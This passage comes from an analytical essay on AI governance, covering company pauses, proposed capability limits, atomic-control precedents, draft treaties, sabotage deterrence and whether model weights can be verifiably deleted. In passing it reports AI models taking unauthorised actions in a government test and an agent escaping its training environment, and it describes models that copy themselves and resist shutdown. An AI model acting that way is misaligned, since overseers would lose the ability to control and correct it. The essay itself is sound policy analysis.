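On 9 June, about two months after the restriction, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The delay gave defenders time to repair software and Anthropic time to build those safeguards. In 2019, OpenAI similarly withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months before publishing the weights. Altman now considers the worry behind that decision misplaced.

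Mythos Preview is a clear case of an owner turning down sales because of danger, but Anthropic kept the model and used its right as owner to exclude others. Keeping a model from the public also does not protect the company from the model. In July a later version, Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute, one of the incidents that led Anthropic to pause training.

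### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control over the future, and that every leading company should be willing to make the same commitment.

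The proposed measure of capability is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If it gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

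Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested this measure a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He published OpenAI's scores and wanted companies to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

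Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores, which companies rarely share, and offering to work on common measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) uses loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool, but argues that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system of limits would have to make up for. The score describes a model after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code.

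A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone could push companies towards this kind of training, which would be bad for safety. According to Nolan, both OpenAI and Anthropic blamed their reinforcement learning environments for some of their models' misbehaviour that summer.

The proposal also leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not. Until somebody settles these points, no company has to change its plans. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested a related limit on how much AI capability could grow each year. Capability then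 grew rapidly for three years without such an agreement.

### Why the companies keep building

The companies explain publicly why they won't stop building AI, starting with the benefit they expect. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, predicts that what people can do with AI will dwarf what they could do with steam engines or electricity. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which also proposes limits, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They add that competition prevents a concentration of power and that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security.

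They also doubt that stopping would work. In the 2023 essay, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever justified building superintelligence despite the risks by arguing that it would be very hard to prevent, because the potential gains were so large and the cost of building it fell every year. OpenAI's Charter adds that the company must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society, and Amodei makes a similar argument for Anthropic.

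Most of these reasons become stronger as AI becomes more powerful, because a more capable system offers larger benefits, matters more to national security and gives its owner more influence. A company that accepts them would therefore decline to own the technology only if its fear grew faster than its reasons for wanting it.

Investors add to the pressure. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Quartz reported that Amodei has called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Anthropic can afford a short delay. Mowshowitz found that it had $131 billion on hand even before its share sale, though its commitments to pay for computing are several times as large. Its founders can outvote shareholders who object to a long pause, but the company would still have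 to pay its creditors.

### Whether the companies would stop

A hopeful reader could point out that executives did not have to say any of this. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, signed a letter in July asking the American government to help create a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Altman and Brockman said that a further pause in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, came "at a real competitive cost". If these leaders would hold back as long as their rivals did, they are in a stag hunt and are looking for a way to trust one another.

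A sceptic would answer that most of the promises depend on conditions that may never be met. A promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of a company while nobody has agreed, and it can make continued development look responsible. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) paraphrases Pachocki as saying that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if it had to, but that one company could not solve the problem and governments would have to help enforce safety standards. This position is somewhat stronger, though OpenAI would still decide when holding back was necessary.

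The record on giving up ownership fits the sceptic's account better than the hopeful one. The companies have paused for weeks at a time and kept their models throughout. They removed or weakened their two most demanding standing limits, OpenAI's profit caps and Anthropic's promise to pause, when competition made them harder to keep. The hopeful account better explains Anthropic's six-week delay, which no incident or rival's agreement forced. It is reasonable to expect more such delays, and perhaps longer ones if the companies can coordinate.

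Offering the companies an agreement that let an outside inspector order them to stop would test the two accounts. Companies that were only waiting for their rivals should accept it, while companies using the condition as an excuse would find fault with the terms. The companies have taken some steps toward such an agreement. OpenAI says that it will work on common standards, including standards for when development should stop, with or without government support. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators will verify safety practices, monitor key figures and report incidents, which is still much less than the power to halt a training run.

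## Treaties, threats and shared ownership between states

Several AI companies say they would slow down if governments helped make their competitors slow down too. Governments face the same problem with one another, but no higher authority can tell them all to stop. They would have to create such an authority by treaty, or rely on threats and promises.

In 1946 the United States offered to hand its monopoly on the atomic bomb to an international agency. This is the closest precedent for a state declining to be the sole owner of a decisive technology.

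### What the atomic authority would have owned

David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, led the board that drew up the plan for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or control every dangerous step from mining ore to making a bomb. The Authority would mine all the world's uranium and thorium, own the refineries and stockpiles, and run the reactors and separation plants that made bomb material, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. It would also do research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of any new danger.

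Countries and companies could still run small research reactors, make radioactive materials for industry and eventually generate power. They would need a licence, and the Authority would lease them fuel it had "denatured", or treated to make it harder to use in a bomb.

The board chose ownership because it did not believe that inspectors could police plants belonging to rival nations. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what each country's mines were for. The board also expected engineers who were developing the technology to notice misuse sooner than people who only inspected it.

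The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. If a country seized the plants on its territory, that would alert all the others, which could then take over the plants on theirs.

The order of steps favoured the United States. The Authority would first survey and control raw materials, and would take over the American plants, stockpiles and weapons secrets later, on a timetable that governments would negotiate. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured Americans that bomb-making facilities would remain in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would be well placed if the plan collapsed. The board also thought that the United States would lose its monopoly anyway, and that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

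The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift punishment for violators that no country could veto, although the UN Charter let any of the five great powers block penalties. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Baruch thought that a country needed "more than words" of reassurance before it gave up a winning weapon. He also did not expect fear to be enough, since "the terror created by weapons has never stopped man from employing them."

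### Why the plan failed

Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. National Library of New Zealand's *RUSSIAN VIEWS ON ATOMIC ENERGY*, a press report from the time, says countries would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and within six months pass laws to punish violations.

Each proposal would have left one side vulnerable. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign geologists and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

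The Soviet Union also objected to the voting rules. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, explains that a majority would have made decisions without answering to the Security Council, and the United States could count on that majority. Gromyko wanted the Security Council, where his country had a veto, to decide any sanctions. According to Papers Past's *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*, a newspaper report from that summer, he also thought the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

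A telegram of 19 December, published by the Wilson Center (1946), contains the main argument against Gromyko's proposal, which is that a ban without a system of control could not protect the countries that obeyed it from those that cheated. The UN's atomic commission endorsed the American approach at the end of that month by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was useless without the Soviet Union.

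A fairer timetable might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

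The American offer is therefore only modest evidence that a state would decline to own a decisive technology alone. It was serious enough to include American plants and secrets, but the United States would have kept its bombs until everyone else had complied. The United States also had a reason to trade in 1946 that it may lack today, because its officials expected rivals to catch up. A country with far more chips than its rivals might instead expect its lead in AI to grow.

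### Selling shares to the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a way to share AI without a new international agency. One or more private companies would develop AGI under their host government's regulations, and people, investment funds and governments around the world would buy shares in them. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country.

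The host government could still block a dangerous product or stop development until the company met safety standards, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. To make that promise harder to break, the company could put data centres and copies of its model weights in several countries. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys to its data centres. If six countries held keys and the computers needed signals from at least three of them to keep running, any four could shut the computers down by withholding their signals.

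Bostrom prefers this model to three better-known ones. The Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, is the usual model for a national effort. An American version for AI would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He puts it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and at 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else.

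Another model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. Bostrom thinks an AI project of this kind would be slow to set up, need huge amounts of government money, and struggle to keep secrets with staff from all over the world. It also would not stop anyone from running a competing project.

Intelsat, a treaty organisation that built a worldwide satellite network, is closer to Bostrom's own proposal. Its member states were shareholders, with votes roughly in proportion to how much they invested in and used the system. Bostrom argues, however, that private investors would make an AI company safer from seizure, because influential people in the host country would lose money if the government took it. Company law is also already in place, while a treaty could take years. He accepts that some countries might prefer an Intelsat for AI, since it would seem more legitimate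 than a foreign company and the host country would be less likely to tax their share of the profits.

Open global investment shares ownership, but spreads profit much more widely than control. In Bostrom's example, different classes of shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1 percent of the shares, all in the top class, and the public held the rest in the bottom class, the founders would have about 91 percent of the votes. Anthropic's founders likewise outvote its public shareholders.

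A more serious problem is that shares would not protect a country from an American military advantage. The United States might refuse to sell its most capable systems abroad, so Chinese shareholders would receive dividends but still be undefended. Bostrom concedes that rivals would probably continue their own projects for this reason, but replies that they would have even stronger reasons to do so if the American project belonged to the state or to a few private owners. A stake might make them slightly less desperate, and they might stop and rely on the shared project if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing could end in extinction.

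Bostrom's reply holds up as a comparison between imperfect options. But a rival would give up its own project only if it was already very afraid of AI, and even then the shares might not be enough. In the earlier race example, the two sides would keep racing at an expected loss unless the follower got about 44 percent of the value, which is more than twice the limit Bostrom suggests for one country.

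### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, want nobody to own superintelligence for the time being. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains their draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop its development, potentially for decades. The two countries would be the first members of the council in charge. The draft depends on these two leading AI powers and supports each one's own efforts to monitor the other, whereas Baruch wanted to remove the great powers' veto over punishment.

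The treaty would limit training according to the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, training would require the coalition's approval and monitoring. Above 10^24, training would be illegal. This limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations. People could keep using existing models.

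To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. It would trace existing ones through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and follow new ones from the few factories that can make them. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors at the monitored sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

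An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. Someone with that many unmonitored chips could therefore break the rules on approval fairly easily, but would find it hard to train a banned model without gathering more. The reasoning behind the atomic authority was similar, and it would have treated any unauthorised uranium mine as a violation. Likewise, an inspector who found 1,000 chips in an undeclared building would not have to prove what they were for.

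The treaty would also ban research into more capable general AI, because better algorithms would let people do more with the chips they were allowed. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. If a country refused to join, the coalition would use export controls and sanctions, then stronger measures to disrupt its projects.

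Such a treaty would bring full restraint while it lasted, but it need not be permanent. The coalition might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had achieved years of success and a cautious project existed under global monitoring, so the halt could end in joint ownership.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that governments would keep to a moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They were criticising voluntary pauses without verification or the threat of force, and the MIRI draft includes both. But two governments would still have to agree to it and stay in it. Scher and colleagues admit that neither was worried enough to do so in mid-2025, and that leaders might later have to choose between the risk of someone else's secret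 project and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

They reply that leaders who understood the danger would find the political will to act, since even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be reason enough. Jones's model gives some reason to doubt this, because a planner who expected AI to double people's lifespans would accept a risk larger than 10 percent. Governments have sometimes been far more cautious. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Calculations put the risk below this, and the test went ahead. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials in a race to accept a risk of 10 percent or more if the alternative is to lose.

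One country could not get the same result by stopping on its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, proposed slowing AI down without stopping it. In its scenario *AI 2040*, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, which the group calls Plan A, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the scenario's six authors, told Axios' *First look* that delay would give society more time to solve the problems superintelligence brings. He also wants AI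 companies to be open about everything except their model weights.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both countries could audit. They would then set a limit on how capable AI could be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI was about as capable as the most brilliant people, keep it in heavily guarded data centres, and use it to work on alignment.

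The AI Futures Project rejects a permanent halt. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, it expects such a halt would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the longer it lasted, the more likely a secret project would be to succeed. As warnings, Alexander cites New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. He reports an estimate that a country hiding 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage.

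Under Plan A, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba would still own, train and sell AI models, but two governments would decide how capable the models could be. Ownership would change more around 2040, when governments that were certain their AI was aligned would give it the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people would continue to make ordinary policy.

The deal could appeal to China because China is behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing. The United States would be giving up a lead, so it would have to fear an uncontrolled race more than a tie. In the scenario it does, after a series of alarming incidents. But the scenario also assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, so it gives little evidence of how a real American government would behave.

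Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that verification would not give either country a reason to stay in the deal as its leaders, technology and relative power changed. The two sides would also have to trust each other's declarations, the monitoring equipment and the people who settled disputes. He notes that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. Plan A partly answers this objection by putting each side's newest computers within the other's reach, so a country that broke the deal could lose them. Both sides would also be getting rich from the AI they were allowed to use. These incentives might not restrain a government that thought it was about to gain a permanent advantage.

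### Threatening to sabotage a sole owner

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals can prevent one state from owning superintelligence even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

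A rival could start by spying on the project and then secretly damage its training data, model weights or chips. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers, cooling systems or power supply, first by hacking and later with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten something unrelated to AI. The owner would find it hard to protect itself, because a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

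Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage would deter a state from completing or using a system that could dominate the others, but states would keep their less powerful AI. This threat gives a selfish government a good reason to decline sole ownership. Unlike the shared catastrophe in Tan's model, sabotage would mainly hurt the country that tries to become the owner, and that country can avoid it by holding back.

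Whether the threat of sabotage deters a government depends on how much it would lose if its attempt failed. Suppose a government expects to gain 100 from sole possession of superintelligence and to lose 10 if a rival wrecks its project. It should still try unless the chance of sabotage is above about 91 percent. If the gain is 1,000, the chance has to be above 99 percent. If the gain is 100 but the rival would also retaliate, raising the loss to 100, a 50 percent chance would be enough to deter it. This helps to explain why a rival might threaten to do more than sabotage the data centre.

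But retaliation against a nuclear power could start a nuclear war, and a government might not believe that its rival would take that risk over an AI project that might never succeed. The rival would also have to know when to act. If it attacked too early, it might start a conflict over a harmless system, and if it waited too long, it would be defenceless.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can reduce these risks by agreeing in advance on what would provoke each kind of attack, building data centres far from cities, and letting inspectors tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also prefer hacking to missiles, partly because training is so unpredictable that the victim might not notice the sabotage. Secret sabotage can delay a project, but it is a poor deterrent because an owner who blames bad luck has no reason to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness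 to attack must be common knowledge, so at least some threats would have to be open.

*Superintelligence Strategy* described mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, as the default between AI powers in 2025. The companies' behaviour in 2026 suggests that the threat has had little deterrent effect so far. They have built their largest data centres above ground, where satellites can see them. They may think they are still far from the point at which anyone would attack, or they may not believe the threat at all.

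The authors do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections, because a state that let others see its work would be less likely to be attacked. Under that threat, states could reach an agreement they would have refused in calmer times.

### Promising not to use it against others

A state with a large lead in AI might instead try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could do this if it expected to have AI powerful enough to destroy other countries' independence. They use "restraint" to mean a policy of not threatening another country's survival with AI, even when it would be easy to do so. Under this policy, the state would still build and own the AI.

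They give two main ways to make the promise believable. The United States could send costly signals, which are actions that would do a government too much harm if it planned to break its word. For example, it could make the promise so publicly that breaking it would ruin its reputation. It could also offer what they call foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that would leave it unable to threaten others in this way. The measures they discuss include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behaviour and designing hardware that keeps AI from having certain abilities.

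But an aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had the AI. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A damaged reputation matters to a country that needs allies and trading partners, but perhaps not to one that can defeat everybody. They also describe a type shift problem, where a sincere government might change its mind or lose an election. A rival has to trust whoever is in charge when the AI arrives, who may not be the person who made the promise.

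A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that written limits on a more powerful model would last, given the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of Claude. The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is an older reason to doubt such promises.

Patell and Guest admit that the promise would be very hard to make credible if everyone were certain that the United States was about to become all-powerful, but they argue that real governments are much less certain. A rival might doubt that AI could ever give one country such power, that the United States would get it, or that the United States would want to use it that way. The promise then only has to reduce the overall risk enough to make an attack seem unnecessary.

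For example, suppose a rival would attack if it saw more than a 10 percent chance that the United States would use AI to destroy it as an independent state. If the rival was certain that AI could do this and that the United States would have it first, the United States would have to convince it that the chance of bad intentions was no more than 10 percent. If the rival saw only a 50 percent chance that AI could do this, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then have it first, the chance of bad intentions could be as high as 40 percent, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1.

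This is a good reason to make such promises, but it weakens as AI improves. Each new model could settle some of the rival's doubts about what AI can do, so the United States' promises would be hardest to believe when it most needed the rival to believe them. Experts also disagree about how likely rivals are to start a war over AI. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range.

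Some Americans might see any such promise as an unnecessary concession. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would make it in its own interest, to avoid a disastrous war. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable, even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war. The United States still kept its nuclear weapons, and it would also keep its AI under such a promise.

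### The diplomacy of 2026

The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in the second half of 2026 but published very little about what they had agreed. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China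 leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

Even if Bessent was right, the agreement would affect only how armies use AI. A government could obey it and still build the most powerful system possible, as long as a person approved the system's military decisions. Neither side announced a limit on training or an inspection of the other's data centres.

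On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to have AI tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, the two governments that any treaty would need most.

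Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His call is not binding, and a year is very little time for a treaty with real inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, took almost three years to come into force after states signed it.

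None of these steps requires a government or company to give up an AI system, share one or leave one unbuilt. The incident channel between the United States and China may be the most useful in the short term. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory in one country and damaged computers in the other, the second country's government might think it was under attack, and a quick explanation could keep it from retaliating.

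## Whether an owner can give up an AI system once it exists

A government or company that decided to give up transformative AI would have to get rid of it and convince its rivals that it had. South Africa was able to do this with its nuclear weapons because inspectors could account for its enriched uranium. AI has no ingredient that can be tracked in the same way, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Chips come closest, but a trained model is software, and anyone who has it can copy it.

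### Copying and deleting weights

Peter Barnett, a MIRI researcher studying how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte. Some newer models are larger. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) puts the weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at about 1,560 gigabytes, which still fits on a portable hard drive.

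Training a model creates many copies of it, because developers run it on many chips at once and regularly save its weights in case something goes wrong. To delete the model, they would have to find all of these copies, plus any that an employee or a spy had taken.

Even a developer that deleted every copy of its model might be unable to prove it. Inspectors could watch it erase every disk they knew about, but they would still worry about copies on other disks. Barnett argues that tamper-proof records of the training would not prove deletion, because somebody might still extract the weights from the hardware, and the developer could do this more easily than an outsider. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

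Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a partial remedy. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would record a digital fingerprint of all the data that passed through. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and demand that a secure facility check the data behind it. Building a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Such checks might show that a model had stayed in the building since the devices were installed, but not that nobody had copied it earlier.

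An owner might prefer to keep the model and remove only its dangerous abilities, much as South Africa kept its enrichment technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model are one to five years away. Current methods are not good enough, and the problem may be unsolvable for advanced AI. Any copy made before the removal would still have the dangerous abilities.

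Rivals may not need certainty about each other's compliance, however. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many inspections a ban on nuclear tests would require. According to War on the Rocks, each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. They could not settle on a number, and the treaty they eventually signed left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

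In the earlier race example, an owner should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than about 58 percent likely to deploy. It should therefore still hold back if it saw a 30 percent chance that the rival had kept a copy and would use it. With several rivals, it would need more assurance about each one.

### Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it

Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a single cluster of only a few chips can run it. During training, the chips process an enormous amount of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights. Running the finished model takes only enough chips to hold the weights in memory and calculate the answers. Kimi K3's weights would take up less than 49 gigabytes per chip if split evenly over 32 chips.

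This is a problem for any treaty that monitors only large groups of chips. The MIRI draft agreement would let people keep the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips without monitoring. Together, 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. That is too little for Kimi K3 without compression, but enough for V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which needs about 890 gigabytes. Barnett thinks that a group of chips small enough to go unmonitored could very probably run a catastrophically dangerous model.

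A few chips can run only a few copies at a time, though. A government that secretly kept the weights but gave up its data centres could not run enough copies to manage its whole economy or army. Control over chips would therefore limit what the government gained by cheating. That limit is less reassuring if a single copy could help somebody make a biological weapon, or if a few copies could work out how to train a stronger model with less computing power.

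Barnett therefore uses a broad definition of "catastrophically dangerous". It covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. If nobody has built such a model, governments can leave people free to use existing AI and monitor only the training of new models. Once somebody has, governments would also have to monitor how people use even fairly small groups of chips.

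### Four ways to lose the option of restraint

Barnett asks whether governments could still stop AI development if they came to believe that it posed unacceptable risks. He identifies 15 developments that could prevent them, in four groups, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untracked hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | Defeating the monitoring of chips |
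| Weakened training limits | More efficient algorithms; new approaches to AI | Training spread over many small sites; failure of limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate by itself | | |
| Lost political support | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Company influence; refusal of inspections; lack of enforcement |

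A few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing. Smugglers leave few records, and governments may not want inspectors to count the chips at secret military sites. Governments that expected a ban might even stockpile chips beforehand, which could make the ban harder to enforce. If countries could not trust the monitoring, they could switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the benefits of the AI they already had.

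Limits on training fail if developers learn to do more with less computing power, or to train a large model on many small groups of chips. Governments would therefore also have to restrict some research for a halt to last more than a few months. The interviews that the MIRI draft proposes would miss researchers who moved to uncooperative countries, and would achieve little once AI systems could do the research themselves.

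All three developments involving dangerous models are almost impossible to reverse. The most extreme is the release of a model that can acquire computers, copy itself to them and resist shutdown. Barnett cites a RAND report on countermeasures such as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, and warns that even these might not work.

The political problems are mostly easier to reverse than the technical developments. Governments that refuse inspections today might accept them after a frightening incident, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But governments might agree to stop only after a dangerous model had spread, and their agreement would not undo that.

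### How quickly training limits weaken

More efficient algorithms and better data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At a factor of 3, training that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 (100,000/3^4) after four years, assuming that the chips and the length of the training stay the same. If each chip also became 30 percent faster every year, about 430 would be enough.

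The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly reduction in computing power needed | Chips needed after four years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6,250 | 12.6 |
| 3 times | 1,235 | 8.0 |
| 6 times | 77 | 4.9 |
| 10 times | 10 | 3.8 |
| 60 times | Fewer than 1 | 2.1 |

A limit on chips could therefore be useful for more than a decade or for barely two years. A limit on total computing power would weaken in the same way. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing power to train as the MIRI draft would allow. If training became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match the model without exceeding the limit after about 15 months. If it became ten times as efficient each year, that would take about seven months.

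Nobody knows the true rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put it at roughly 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about 6, with a range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The highest figure in Barnett's range comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which also gives an estimate of 16 from the same data on models from 2023 to 2025.

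In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho (2026) gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He explains that researchers often don't know how much computing power went into a model, and that developers may train models to do well on the tests used to compare them. He also accepts that an assumption in one of his papers may have made progress look much faster than it was.

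The rate might fall if governments stopped the largest training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the main improvements of the past decade help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier estimate put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but the gain for very small runs may have been only about 20-fold. If this pattern holds, the table overstates how dangerous small groups of chips would be.

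Some of the measured progress also comes from distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. Ho describes an early case where a distilled model kept 97 percent of the original's abilities while using 3 percent of the computing power. During a halt, developers would have no new, stronger models to distill. But if existing models were good enough to do AI research, progress might speed up even though nobody was training a larger one.

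### Dependence on AI

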